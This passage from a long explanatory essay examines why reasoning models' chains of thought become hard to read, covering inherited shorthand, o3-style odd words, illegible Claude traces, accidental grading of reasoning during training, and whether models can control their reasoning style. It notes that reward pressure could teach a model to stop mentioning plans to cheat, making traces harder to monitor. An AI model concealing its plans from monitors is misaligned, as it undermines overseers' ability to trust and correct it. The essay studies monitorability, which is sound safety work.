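An efficient new code should express the same content in fewer tokens. In one trace, DeepSeek-V3.2 replaced the animals' names with abbreviations, and 1a3orn checked how many tokens each version took:

| Full word | Tokens | Abbreviation | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | Dg | 2 |
| Fish | 1 | Fs | 2 |
| Cat | 1 | Ct | 1 |
| Bird | 1 | Bd | 1 |

None of the four abbreviations saves a token, and two use an extra one. A longer passage took 92 tokens in the shorthand and 89 with the words written out. Abbreviations like these save effort for a person writing or typing, which suggests that the model learned them from people.

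This comparison covers one passage, with a difference of three tokens, and tests only the abbreviations. Leaving out verbs does save tokens. Suppose clipped notes take 80 tokens where full sentences take 100, and abbreviated names add three. The notes still save 17 tokens, and training would reinforce the abbreviations along with everything else in the trace. Abbreviations that save no tokens fit the inheritance explanation well, because a style learned from people would include habits that are no use to a model.

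The token count is much weaker evidence against the language drift described in the first explanation, because language that drifts by chance need not be efficient either. 1a3orn accepts this. Drift towards language that is no more or less expressive than English is a separate possibility, which 1a3orn thinks unlikely but did not set out to refute.

### A typing error without a keyboard

In another example, a model wrote 也不知到 instead of 也不知道, roughly "also don't know". The final characters, 到 and 道, are both pronounced *dào*. Many people type Chinese by spelling out the sound on a Latin keyboard and picking a character from a list, and it is easy to pick the wrong one. 1a3orn has seen a few such errors and takes them as evidence that models imitate people who are thinking and typing quickly.

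A random error would rarely produce a character with the right sound, so this one very probably came from human text. But the text needn't have been someone's working notes, since people make the same mistake in chat messages and forum posts. A model whose language had drifted could make typing errors too, because all the Chinese it knows ultimately comes from people. The error also doesn't explain why a model would switch to Chinese in the middle of an English trace, which DeepSeek-V3.2 does even though its training included a reward for staying in one language.

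Inheritance could also explain why R1's performance dropped slightly when DeepSeek-AI rewarded consistent language in training. As 1a3orn points out, such a reward would also penalize a model that reproduced a bilingual person's notes word for word. The drop therefore doesn't show that the model had invented anything.

1a3orn read hundreds of traces from open-weight models and found only imitations of human shorthand. 1a3orn adds that English can carry far more information than current traces put into it. A good essayist writes much more densely than a reasoning model does, so traces could become much denser before a model needed a new language. Even in English, though, denser traces could be hard for others to read, as Schoen's comparison with private notes suggests.

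### From one model to the next

Developers often prepare a new model for reinforcement learning by training it on an earlier model's traces. They can then use the finished model's traces to prepare the next one. 1a3orn expects this cycle to continue and thinks midtraining largely determines the style of the reasoning. If the old traces contain odd wording, the new model learns it before its own reinforcement learning begins, much as students picked up their teachers' vocabulary in the distillation experiments.

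Both OpenAI and Anthropic reuse output in this way. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* says that OpenAI is known to fine-tune some models on the outputs of previous ones, and warns that the new models may inherit reasoning that is hard to monitor. (CoT is short for chain of thought.) Anthropic's April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview discloses that the model's early training included transcripts from earlier models, which had learned from still earlier ones in a similar way.

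A developer could filter out traces with odd wording before training a new model on the rest. If 40% of the old traces contained odd words and the filter caught nine in ten of those, about 6% of the remaining traces would still contain them. If the new model copied that rate and its traces went through the same filter, the share would fall below 1% in the training data for the next model. Filtering should therefore remove the oddities quickly unless reinforcement learning makes them common again. But if almost every old trace contains some odd wording, as may be true of o3, a strict filter would leave hardly any data.

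### "Marinade" in three OpenAI models

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has published excerpts from the reasoning traces of several OpenAI models. The GPT-5 excerpts include the words "marinade", "illusions" and "overshadow", which also appear throughout o3's reasoning. "Marinade" and "illusions" also appear in the excerpts from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI released in November 2025. A forum user looked for the same style in DeepSeek and Qwen traces but did not find it.

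These shared words are the best evidence that models inherit language from one another. If each model's language had drifted separately and by chance, the three would be very unlikely to share the word "marinade". Sullivan and Koller's experiments support this, since separate runs of the Llama and Gemma models seemed to drift in different directions.

How the words were passed on is less clear. OpenAI may have trained GPT-5 on o3's traces, GPT-5 may be a continuation of o3, or the models may share a pretrained base that makes these words likely. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) describes that model as built on an update to the company's "foundational reasoning model", a description compatible with all three possibilities. In any of these cases, the models are not independent examples. 1a3orn argues that anyone who already counts o3 as evidence of strange language shouldn't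 count GPT-5 as a second case.

The later models also differ from o3. In METR's excerpts, GPT-5 sometimes writes a pair of quotation marks where a word should be, which readers of o3's traces had not noticed. Two GPT-5.2 traces printed in a paper on how well models can control their reasoning contain none of o3's odd words. But two traces are a small sample, and excerpts chosen for publication can't show how often a word occurs.

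### A jump in foreign words

For foreign words there is an actual count. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card, from February 2026, includes measurements by Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception. Apollo calculated what share of each model's reasoning tokens used a non-Latin script:

| Model | Non-Latin share | Tokens per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.016% | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 Robin Alpha | 0.012% | 1.2 |
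| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.55% | 55 |

The foreign words often make sense in context, like the Chinese words in DeepSeek-V3.2's traces. They appear more often when the model's reasoning has broken down into repetitive loops, so part of the increase could come from more looping.

Inheritance alone can't easily explain this jump. If GPT-5.3-Codex had simply copied the traces of GPT-5 or GPT-5.2, it would mix languages about as often as they do, but it mixes them at least 34 times as often. Different training data, a change in the reward, or longer reinforcement learning could be responsible. OpenAI hasn't published enough about the training to tell.

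### Card puzzles and skulls

A more recent case comes from Anthropic, whose models had a reputation for readable reasoning. The *System Card* (June 2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes the model's reasoning as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models. The reasoning is often telegraphic or full of jargon, and a few passages are almost completely illegible.

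Anthropic had other models summarize several hundred thousand transcripts from the training run, and its researchers reviewed the summaries and some of the transcripts. They found illegible reasoning in a few reinforcement learning tasks with long traces. The model began to use invented jargon, unusual punctuation and emojis, and it usually returned to more normal language just before it used a tool or replied to a person. The worst examples came from a card puzzle. Near the end of training, the model started the puzzle in understandable language, but most of the long traces gradually became incomprehensible. Anthropic's example joins playing cards, arrows and fragments of English with hyphens, adds rows of skull emojis, and includes swearing in German.

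Parts of this trace look like a frustrated person's notes, and the decline over its length resembles what 1a3orn found in DeepSeek-V3.2. But people's notes are very unlikely to be the source of the whole style, and Anthropic's earlier models were easier to read. This suggests that reinforcement learning on certain tasks can make a readable model's reasoning much harder to read. Anthropic doesn't report how often the model's reasoning on the puzzle was illegible earlier in training, which would show how much of the change happened during this run.

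### Whether a good start keeps traces legible

Most models' traces have stayed closer to English. The blogger nostalgebraist, who reran Jose's legibility test, thinks this may be because of how the models wrote when training began. In his view, pressure to get answers right has little effect on how legible a trace is, at least at current levels of ability, because many styles work about equally well. Legibility then depends on details of the training and on the model's initial style. A model that starts with clear traces will mostly get its correct answers from clear traces, so training will reinforce them.

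His main evidence is that many other models, including Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi, write more readably than o3. Some of these are more capable than o3, and some probably went through more reinforcement learning. If o3's language were the normal result of rewarding correct answers, he would expect another developer who used a simple recipe and didn't worry about legibility to have ended up with something similar. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero in roughly that way, but as he remembers it, the traces were much easier to read than o3's.

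This evidence comes mostly from his own reading of traces, and he says there is little research on what makes them legible. He thinks OpenAI may have put less pressure on o3's traces than other developers put on theirs. Nobody has said how to recognize a good starting point except by the legible traces that follow from it, so the view can explain why a model is legible but can't predict which models will be.

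### What Anthropic has disclosed about Claude

Schoen, who argues for drift by default, objects that training may have pushed the legible models to write legibly. His main example is Anthropic's Claude models, because Anthropic has disclosed several ways that training affected their reasoning text.

The largest was a technical error in the training of Mythos Preview. In about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes, the code that computes the reward could see the model's reasoning. According to Anthropic, the error affected computer-use tasks, office tasks and a small set of science and engineering tasks, as well as the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In some cases the reward code included preference models, which score how good a response is. Anthropic doesn't know whether the error had a significant effect on the model's reasoning.

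*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*, which Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research co-wrote, describes an earlier, separate error that exposed a much smaller number of Opus 4.6's traces to the reward, mostly near the end of training. Claude Opus 4's traces had also been exposed to the reward, apparently because Anthropic hadn't decided whether to prevent this.

A visible trace only matters if it changes the reward. A commenter on the article argued that it wouldn't in tasks like these, where only completing the job counts. The reply was that a preference model could easily give a lower score to a trace in which the model announces that it will cheat. But that penalty would target the trace's content, so it could teach a model to stop mentioning its plans without making its sentences any clearer. A preference model might also give higher scores to traces that are easier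 for it to read, but none of the disclosures show that this happened.

Greenblatt suspects that the accidental grading of traces was not the main source of pressure on them. Claude doesn't separate its reasoning sharply from its answers and sometimes reasons in the answer itself, so training on the answers can spill over into the reasoning. If he is right, a model that learns to write clear answers may also write clearer traces, even if its developer never scores them. Redwood Research also thinks that spillover and training on older models' outputs may matter more than a small share of accidentally graded traces.

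Data from earlier models could also pass on the style. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview descends from some models that had incentives to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Anthropic also filtered some of the transcripts with tools that could read the reasoning. So even if the reward code had never had access to a reasoning trace, the model would have learned from text shaped by earlier pressure.

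OpenAI's models are also an imperfect comparison. OpenAI has disclosed that grader models could read the reasoning during some of its reinforcement learning, including in 1.5% of the attempts in the affected part of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training. Its investigation found no measurable effect on the graders' scores or on how well monitors could use the traces. Redwood Research largely agreed, but warned that the tests could have missed a weak effect on rare statements.

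### Nostalgebraist's reply

nostalgebraist answers that pressure on a trace doesn't always make it more legible. He points to o3's safety training, which by Schoen's own account made the repeated strings more common. It is therefore far from obvious that Claude's traces became clearer because a grader with no instructions about them happened to see some of them. Schoen responds that these are different kinds of pressure. Fine-tuning on safety examples had one effect on o3, and rewarding a model for how its reasoning looks could have quite another.

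nostalgebraist also turns to R1 and its cleaned-up training traces. In Jose's comparison of 14 models, *Reasoning models sometimes output illegible chains of thought*, R1-Zero had a mean illegibility score of 4.59 and R1 a score of 4.30. On those figures, the cleaning made little difference. But nostalgebraist's own rerun on a better host nearly halved R1's score. If R1-Zero's score was sound, the cleaning helped a great deal, and if the host had run that model badly too, the comparison can't settle anything.

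He also complains that hidden training could be used to explain away any model's legible reasoning, but Anthropic's disclosures allow a more specific account. nostalgebraist understands that Anthropic rewarded or penalized reasoning text directly in its older models, stopped doing so from Claude 4.5 onwards, and continued to start new models on older models' traces. The new models' reasoning stayed readable, as one would expect if starting from readable traces is enough. The accidental exposure of later models' traces makes this weaker evidence than it first appeared. Both explanations could still be right, since training pressure could have made the early traces readable and later models could have inherited that style.

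### Where the first odd trace came from

Inheritance can explain why GPT-5 writes "marinade", but not why o3 did, because people don't use the word that way in their notes. OpenAI may have trained o3 on the traces of an older model that already used it, but that model's use of the word would still need explaining. The meanings of "watchers" and "aggregator" also appeared to change during o3's own reinforcement learning, and o3 can't have inherited those changes from text it had learned before.

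The style may have begun as noise during training. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, the small forum project with DeepSeek's distilled models, found that stray words appeared at high temperature. If a developer trained the next model on every trace with a correct answer, that model would learn such words as normal vocabulary, even if its own training used a lower temperature. Nobody has shown that this happened at OpenAI.

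1a3orn thinks a flaw in training caused o3's repetitive text, and expects OpenAI to remove the repetition because it has no benefit. That may be right, but the explanation doesn't identify the flaw. DeepSeek-V3.2's clipped notes can be explained without such a flaw, because people wrote notes like that long before models could copy them.

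## Third explanation: style is a shallow habit that context or light training can switch

The third explanation is that a model has several reasoning styles available at once, and that an effort label, an opening word or a small amount of training selects one. Inheritance may explain where a style such as DeepSeek-V3.2's clipped notes came from, but not why a model uses that style on a given problem, since a model that has learned to write notes can usually still write full sentences. If the third explanation is right, switching styles leaves the model's ability to solve problems largely intact, even if its scores fall.

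### How a score can fall while ability stays the same

Think of the model's output as a mixture of styles:

P(trace) = sum over styles of P(style) × P(trace | style).

A switch changes P(style), the share of problems on which the model uses each style, but not its accuracy within each style. Suppose a model solves 85% of problems in its usual style and 40% in one it has hardly practised. If it uses the usual style 95% of the time, it solves about 83% of problems. If training then cuts the usual style's share to 10%, the score falls to 44.5%. Restoring the usual style would bring the score back without teaching the model any mathematics.

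A small cue can be enough to switch the style, because a first sentence in one style makes that style more probable in the second. The opening words of gpt-oss's traces change with the effort setting, whether or not that setting also caps trace length. Distillation also partly selects among existing habits, since many of a distilled model's sentences are "boosted" ones that the student could already write.

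### "Okay" as a trigger

Qwen3 models can answer with or without reasoning first. To turn reasoning off, the software writes an empty trace for the model, consisting of the marker that opens the reasoning, the marker that closes it, and a blank line. With reasoning on, the trace almost always starts with "Okay". Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mid-Think*, tested whether these surface details control the model's behaviour. They gave Qwen3-8B different openings and measured its accuracy, in per cent:

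| Opening | MATH500 | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty trace (reasoning off) | 83.2 | 21.3 | 37.5 |
| Usual marker, "Okay" (reasoning on) | 94.6 | 71.6 | 60.9 |
| Empty trace, then "Okay" | 92.3 | 55.3 | 47.3 |
| "Okay" without an opening marker | 94.1 | 72.7 | 59.3 |
| Made-up marker, then "Okay" | 94.0 | 72.7 | 56.6 |

Adding "Okay" after an empty trace recovered about two-thirds of the lost accuracy on AIME and somewhat less than half on GPQA. The last two rows are weaker evidence that the word itself matters. They leave out the empty trace, so the model might have reasoned whatever the first word was. Comparing "Okay" with another first word is more informative. When Yang and colleagues put an empty trace and a made-up marker before "Okay", the model scored 92.3% on MATH500. With "We" in place of "Okay", it scored 82.2%, about the same as with reasoning off.

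The trigger word seems to come from the training data. DASD-4B-Thinking, which Yan and colleagues distilled from gpt-oss, starts its traces with "We need", and "We" works as a trigger for it. So inheritance may explain which word became the trigger, while the third explanation may account for the word's effect.

When "Okay" followed an empty trace and a made-up marker, Qwen3-8B's responses on MATH500 were about half as long as with reasoning on. Yang and colleagues describe this as an intermediate mode of thinking, which they call Mid-Think. The model could instead be reasoning fully on some problems and hardly at all on others, and average length and accuracy can't distinguish the two explanations.

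Training can also make a reasoning style appear without its usual trigger. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning on 5,000 problems with reasoning switched off. Its AIME score in that mode rose from 21.3% to 62.9%, and its responses became three times as long, with many more uses of "wait". The model had apparently started to reason at length in the mode meant for quick answers.

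### Fine-tuning on another model's chat answers

The most detailed test of whether ability survives a change of style is a study of off-model fine-tuning, or supervised fine-tuning on another model's text. Researchers published it on an online forum in May 2026. They collected teacher models' answers to Alpaca, a set of generic chat prompts, and trained student models on those answers by adjusting a small set of added weights. They then gave each student 200 problems from each of four tests.

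The students mostly kept their scores on MMLU and on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions. Some did much worse on Olympiad problems and on MATH-500, with the largest MATH-500 drops on its harder levels. An MMLU answer takes a single token, while the mathematics problems need long working, so the damage seemed specific to reasoning. Removing mathematics questions from the training prompts made no difference.

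With 200 problems, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so small drops may be due to chance. Most of the students also wrote their working in the answer itself, without a separate trace. The experiments therefore test how a model writes when it solves a problem, and the results may not carry over to a trained reasoning model.

### Weak teachers, improbable text and noisy weights

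Qwen students lost ability even when they learned from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which are both stronger models, so imitating a weaker teacher can't explain every loss. It might explain some, because a student could infer a teacher's ability from its chat answers and then perform at that level, even with no test problems in the training data.

A line fitted to the student's loss against the gap in ability between student and teacher reached zero loss only where the teacher outscored the student by 13 points, and it predicted a substantial loss even when the teacher was as good as the student. Weaker teachers tended to do more damage, but much of that pattern came from the Llama models, which are poor at mathematics. Without them, the correlation fell to 0.39.

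The second hypothesis was that training on improbable text damages the student because fitting it moves the weights erratically. Improbability is usually measured by perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. If a student gives every token of a text a probability of 0.2, the perplexity is 5. The perplexity of the teacher's answers only weakly predicted how much ability the student lost. The experimenters also trained students on lists of three-digit numbers written by the teacher, which had higher perplexity than the chat answers but did much less damage. This second result is weaker evidence against the hypothesis than the first, because part of the lists' perplexity is unavoidable, since arbitrary numbers can't be predicted well, and so the lists may have moved the student's weights very little.

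To test whether off-model training works like random noise in the weights, the experimenters trained students on an equal mix of their own answers, labelled "mode A" in the system prompt, and the teacher's answers, labelled "mode B". The students did worse only when the prompt specified mode B, whereas noise should have harmed them in both modes.

This comes close to demonstrating a switch, because the same weights reasoned well or badly depending on a label. But it doesn't show that ordinary off-model training leaves the old ability in place. Half of the training text here was the student's own, which may have protected abilities it would otherwise have lost.

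### The case for an unfamiliar style

The experimenters favor the hypothesis that the student adopts the teacher's way of reasoning and is bad at it. Qwen models normally lay out mathematics with headings and typeset formulas, but they stop after training on Llama-8B's answers. Earlier reinforcement learning had only taught them to solve problems in their own style. The experimenters give five pieces of evidence, which they consider weak individually but compelling together.

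Their main evidence is that the loss was easy to reverse. They fine-tuned the damaged students on a small number of chat answers that the same students had written before the off-model training. This usually restored most of the lost performance, although the answers were unrelated to the tests. A few generic answers are unlikely to have retaught the students Olympiad mathematics, so much of the ability must have survived. The fine-tuning may have restored more than the style, though. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that training on a model's own text prevents forgetting in general, and works as well as training on the original pretraining data.

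Starting the response of a damaged Qwen student with text written by the original student improved it much faster than the same text improved Llama models. This second piece of evidence suggests that Qwen needed only a push towards its old style. But Llama models are also worse at mathematics, and may have been less able to use a good start.

The third piece of evidence is the number lists, which contain no reasoning for a student to imitate. The fourth comes from two Qwen3 models that the experimenters trained on the teacher's answers with reasoning switched off, then tested with reasoning on. These models lost less ability, as we would expect if the training had not changed the style of their traces.

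*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) reports a result that seems to conflict with this. Fine-tuning a reasoning model on answers without reasoning traces cut its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5% and made its responses much shorter. The results probably differ because the Qwen3 models learned the teacher's answers in a separate mode. If the training doesn't mark such a mode, a model can learn to skip its reasoning altogether.

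The fifth piece of evidence comes from inoculation prompting, in which the prompt asks for an unwanted behaviour during training but not afterwards. The experimenters put examples of the teacher's answers in the training prompts. A student can then match the teacher by following the examples, so it needs to change its default style less. The teacher's examples reduced the damage in Qwen-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1, but helped Llama-70B and Qwen-4B less. Examples written by a Qwen model instead of the teacher never helped.

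In a further experiment, students answered the chat prompts as pirates and were then trained on those answers without the pirate instruction. They lost little ability except on IFEval, which penalizes some features of pirate talk. Either odd vocabulary isn't enough to harm reasoning and the damage comes from deeper habits, such as how the student orders and checks its steps, or the pirate talk never spread to the mathematics.

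de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, came closer to changing the writer and nothing else. They took advice that GPT-4.1 had written and had either GPT-4.1 or the student, Qwen3.5-4B, rewrite it to make its reasons more explicit. Students trained on their own rewrites kept more of their accuracy on GPQA. Rewrites by the more capable Sonnet 5 also lowered accuracy, while those by Qwen3.6-27B, a larger relative of the student, preserved it about as well as the student's own. This is good independent evidence against the weak-teacher hypothesis. It also suggests that closeness to the student's own way of writing matters more than who the writer is.

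### Where recovery falls short

If off-model training only makes the old style rarer, a student given enough attempts should still solve the problems it could solve before. With 64 attempts at each Olympiad problem, Qwen-30B still solved fewer problems after training on Llama-8B's answers than before, though the gap was smaller than with fewer attempts.

That is weaker evidence of lost ability than it may seem. A student that solves a problem with probability p on each attempt solves it at least once in N attempts with probability

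1 − (1 − p)^N.

With N = 64, a drop in p from 50% to 10% barely changes the chance of at least one success, which stays at about 99.9% or higher. But at p = 1%, that chance is only 47%. The remaining gap could therefore come from problems that the student can still solve, but very rarely. By the same formula, the gap would narrow somewhat even if training had damaged the ability itself without removing it.

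Llama-70B's results are harder to explain. When the experimenters retrained all the weights instead of a small added set, the Qwen students recovered fully after training on their own text, but Llama-70B remained impaired. It also did worse under both mode labels. Its teacher, Llama-8B, comes from the same family, so the teacher's style should have been less foreign to Llama-70B than to the Qwen students. The experimenters suggest that Llama-70B could hardly distinguish the two kinds of answer, but they don't know why this would matter only when all the weights change. The teacher's weakness may better explain the results.

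Reinforcement learning on Olympiad problems also restored ability only sometimes. The experimenters suspect that better settings would have helped. Another possible explanation is that the old style had become too rare for training to reinforce.

Other work suggests that fine-tuning can also do real damage. *Surgical Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers lowered Qwen3-8B's reasoning score from 46.8% to 41.0%, as the style hypothesis would predict. But training on the model's own correct answers, which were already in its style, also caused notable forgetting on general tasks. *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities* reports that lowering the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, greatly reduces the loss of general ability.

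Learning a style might cause the damage directly. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) analyses a classifier that can express each correct answer in several ways. Training it to prefer one expression can shift the boundary between right and wrong answers, so the classifier gets some answers wrong that it previously got right, even though every training example is correct. The model is linear and outputs a single token, so the result shows only that style and ability need not be separate.

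Evidence about the models' internals is mixed. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* finds that fine-tuning a model on text it didn't write substantially changes its internal representations, which seems more than a shallow change. By contrast, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* finds that fine-tuning repurposes some of the base model's existing reasoning features and suppresses others. Suppressed features could explain how a model loses an ability and then quickly regains it.

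### From chat answers to long traces

Distillation on long reasoning traces may work differently from these chat experiments. Both show the student how the teacher writes, but long mathematics traces also give it practice at solving hard problems that way, while short chat answers give it almost none.

In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) tracked student models as they fine-tuned them on about 20,000 correct mathematics traces, mostly written by Qwen3-32B. On many tests, scores fell at first, then rose above their starting level. Responses became much longer as scores fell and shorter again as scores recovered. Early in training, the students often explored one unproductive path after another, so they had picked up the length of the teacher's traces before they could use it well.

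A researcher who stopped at that point might conclude that the teacher's style was harmful. Ren and colleagues compared two training runs of Qwen3-14B-Base with the same number of steps and batch size. One used about 20,000 traces once each, and the other used 2,500 traces eight times each. The student scored 48.0% on AIME24 in the first run and 61.7% in the second, so repeated practice in the new style helped more than variety. Weaker students gained little or got worse, and tended to just write longer responses.

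The students were also base models that had not yet been through reinforcement learning, so they had less of an established style to lose than the students in the off-model study.

Even so, one of Ren and colleagues' results supports the idea that training can draw on existing ability. Training on reasoning traces about a simple number puzzle raised Qwen3-14B-Base's AIME24 score from 14.7% to 41.7%. Training on worked solutions to real mathematics problems, with the reasoning traces removed, raised it only to 17.0%. The puzzle traces can't have taught the student much competition mathematics, but they could have taught it to backtrack and check. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, shows that researchers still dispute whether this kind of training adds ability or mostly changes behaviour.

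### Easy to retrain, hard to instruct

Asking a model for a different reasoning style usually fails, though it should work if several styles are available and a small cue can select one. *ReasonIF* (2025) tested open models on instructions about their traces, such as which language to use or how long to reason. Even the best model complied in fewer than 25% of its traces, and compliance was lower on harder problems.

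OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reports on 13 models and a wider set of instructions, such as writing only in lowercase or avoiding a certain word. Compliance ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. It was higher in larger models but fell as models reasoned for longer. It also dropped more than tenfold in a small Olmo model during reinforcement learning. The models often noted in their traces that they were breaking the instruction but kept breaking it, and OpenAI doesn't know why.

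Small risks compound here too, as they do when a student departs from its teacher's text. If each sentence has a 98% chance of following the rule, a trace of a hundred sentences has only a 13% chance of following it throughout. A model with a low score can therefore still have a good deal of partial control.

In April 2026, Nishimura-Gasparian, working with METR, showed that a little training improves compliance. He had four open models, two from the gpt-oss family and two from Qwen3, write ordinary traces. He then edited the traces to follow instructions from *ReasonIF*, for example by capitalizing every letter, deleting the commas or having GPT-4.1 translate the text. Fine-tuning on 240 such examples raised the models' average compliance with OpenAI's separate set of instructions from 2.9% to 8.8%.

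Nishimura-Gasparian concludes that the models could already control their traces to some extent and that fine-tuning brought this out. That seems right for some instructions. When he asked the larger gpt-oss model to reason in French, it wrote that it should but continued in English, while the fine-tuned version reasoned in French. The two sets of instructions overlap, since both ask for capital letters, but excluding that instruction only lowers the average gain from 5.9 points to 5.0. Gpt-oss improved more than Qwen, and over 90% of the traces still failed.

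A model can be easy to retrain but bad at following instructions about its reasoning style if it already has the requested style but the instruction has too little influence on which style it uses. Effort labels work because developers trained models to respond to them, and "Okay" works because it came before so many reasoning traces in training. Few models have had similar training for a request to reason in capital letters. A few hundred examples may be enough to teach a model to follow such requests in its trace, which would explain why the improvement extended to new instructions.

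### Why instructions fail at the first word

In *The First Few Tokens Matter*, Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026) found evidence for this account in the first token of the trace. Without a style instruction, Qwen3-32B started its reasoning with "Okay" or "Alright" more than 99.99% of the time. With one, it did so 99.84% of the time. The chance of any other opening rose at least sixteenfold, from under 0.01% to 0.16%, which is still only about one trace in 600.

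So the instruction has an effect that a reader of the traces would almost never see. Fine-tuning changes the same probabilities much more. If a training example starts with a token of probability 0.16%, the loss on that token is about 6.4 nats, and each training step strongly pushes the model to make that token more likely.

Van Deventer and colleagues then prevented Qwen3-32B from starting with "Okay" or "Alright" but didn't constrain the rest of the trace. Average compliance across eight instructions, scored from 0 to 1, rose from 0.078 to 0.254. Adding an example of a compliant trace to the prompt raised it to 0.490. With the same two changes, an Olmo model with similarly fixed openings improved from 0.029 to 0.225 and then to 0.374. GLM-5.2, whose openings varied more, averaged 0.50 without either change. This fits the idea that a fixed opening is the obstacle, although GLM-5.2 differs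 from the other models in many other ways.

Nishimura-Gasparian's fine-tuning must have changed more than the opening of the trace. Instructions to avoid a particular word were among those that improved most in his experiment, yet supplying the first few words of a compliant trace did little to help models follow this kind of rule, which they can break at any point. He didn't measure how much of the gain came from the opening and how much came from other changes.

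A model may also follow an instruction about style without reasoning coherently about the problem. Nishimura-Gasparian found that fine-tuning had mixed effects on accuracy. In one test, when instructed to write "meow" between words, the original gpt-oss model considered doing so but never started. The fine-tuned version complied, but its trace contained no coherent reasoning.

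## Does the unusual text help the model reach its answer?

If a word like "marinade" helps a model solve problems, a reward for correct answers will favour it, which alone could explain its spread. If the word does nothing, chance or inheritance becomes a more likely explanation. The idea that models switch between styles fits either result, since a model can switch to a style that helps, hurts or makes no difference.

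Clipped notes can help by saving tokens. DeepSeek-V3.2 saves tokens by dropping verbs, but not by abbreviating words. Whether odd words help depends on the comparison. A trace containing them might lead to more correct answers than no trace, the same trace with those words removed, or a plain-English trace the model could have written instead. Only an advantage over the plain-English trace would suggest that the model had found something better than English.

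### Jose's comparison of 14 models

Jose's 2025 study is the best-known attempt to measure the effect. He gave 14 models questions from GPQA Diamond with the answer options removed, which makes the test harder. Ten were reasoning models: R1, R1-Zero, two Alibaba models (QwQ and a large Qwen3) and six versions of Claude. The others were DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and two models distilled from R1. GPT-4o scored the traces, with higher scores for those that were harder to read.

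A reader can still follow some text with a middling score. In one chemistry trace, R1 wrote "benz Sibelius" instead of "benzyne", but the rest of the sentence made sense. Text that scores 7 or 8 looks mostly like unrelated words.

QwQ had a mean score of 3.78 and the distilled students about 3.3, compared with 4.59 for R1-Zero and 4.30 for R1. Every reasoning model except Claude sometimes wrote illegible traces, then returned to readable prose for the answer. DeepSeek-V3, the starting point for both R1 and R1-Zero, almost never wrote illegible text, so Jose attributed the illegibility to reinforcement learning. Traces usually began clearly and became less legible. They were also less legible on harder questions, even after Jose adjusted for length.

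To test whether QwQ used the illegible text, Jose cut its traces at the first chunk that scored 6 or more, ended the reasoning there and made the model answer immediately. Accuracy fell by 53%, which Jose also describes as a 36% increase in incorrect answers. If every answer counts as either right or wrong, these figures are consistent with accuracy falling from about 40% to about 19%. Jose concluded that the illegible text was useful to the model.

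### What the cut removes

The cut removes everything after the text becomes illegible, including any sensible steps. Suppose a model solving the train problem had written:

> Dep 14:40, +95m = 1h35. Marinade marinade 15:40, marinade 16:15.

Cutting at the first "marinade" also deletes 15:40 and 16:15, the only useful parts of the second sentence, so the model would probably do worse even if "marinade" had contributed nothing. When a reader of Jose's study raised this objection, Jose repeated the test with chunks of 500 characters instead of about 5,000 and got similar results. Smaller chunks make the location more precise, but the cut still removes the useful steps that come after it.

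Jose made the model answer immediately because, when he let it continue, it often wrote at least as much reasoning again. This makes the cut more damaging, since the model can't redo the missing steps.

The January 2026 study *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* found that accuracy rose fastest over the last 40% of a reasoning trace. The study cut traces from five Qwen3 and gpt-oss models at every tenth of their length, closed the reasoning after each cut, and recorded the probability the model gave to each answer letter. On GPQA Diamond, the models scored between 31% and 42% with no trace and between 49% and 73% with the whole trace. Across both of the study's tests, the whole trace raised accuracy by 18 to 33 percentage points.

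Jose's test would therefore remove some of the most valuable text from a trace that becomes illegible two-thirds of the way through, a loss that would matter even if the text were legible. The loss may have been even greater in his version of GPQA, which had no answer options. A model given four options can pick the likeliest one from half-finished work, but without them it has to produce the answer itself.

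The trajectory study also found a case where text changed the answer without adding reasoning. Qwen3-8B became less accurate when it received the last tenth of its own trace. In 27% of its traces, it had used a typesetting command to put a box around the answer, and this formatting made it more likely to choose option A. So a change in accuracy after an edit doesn't prove that the edited text contained a step of the solution.

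### Repeated attempts at one question

Jose also had QwQ answer each of 100 questions 100 times, and checked whether its more legible attempts at a question were right more often. The correlation between legibility and success was positive for some questions and negative for others, and averaged 0.06. With 100 attempts per question, random variation could easily produce a correlation of 0.2 in either direction, so the differences between questions may be largely due to chance.

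If the illegible text were a more powerful way to reason, attempts containing it should have succeeded more often, but they did not. Jose therefore thinks it unlikely that the model had learned an efficient private code. He thinks the text may still serve some function, but no better than ordinary language would.

The odd text could also help even if its correlation with success is near zero. Suppose QwQ writes odd text only when it is stuck, and the text raises its chance of success on those attempts from 30% to 50%. If its other attempts also succeed 50% of the time, attempts with and without odd text will succeed equally often. Harmful text could likewise go undetected if it appeared mostly on attempts that were going well. To rule out both possibilities, an experimenter has to change the text rather than only observe it.

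### The same model on a different host

For *r1 cot illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist reran R1 on a different host, with three attempts at each of 100 questions, and the mean illegibility score fell from 4.30 to 2.30. No trace in the rerun scored above 5. Jose's paper reported that 29.4% of traces scored above 7, but nostalgebraist could not reproduce that share from the published data.

The answers improved as well:

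| R1's answers | Original host | New host |
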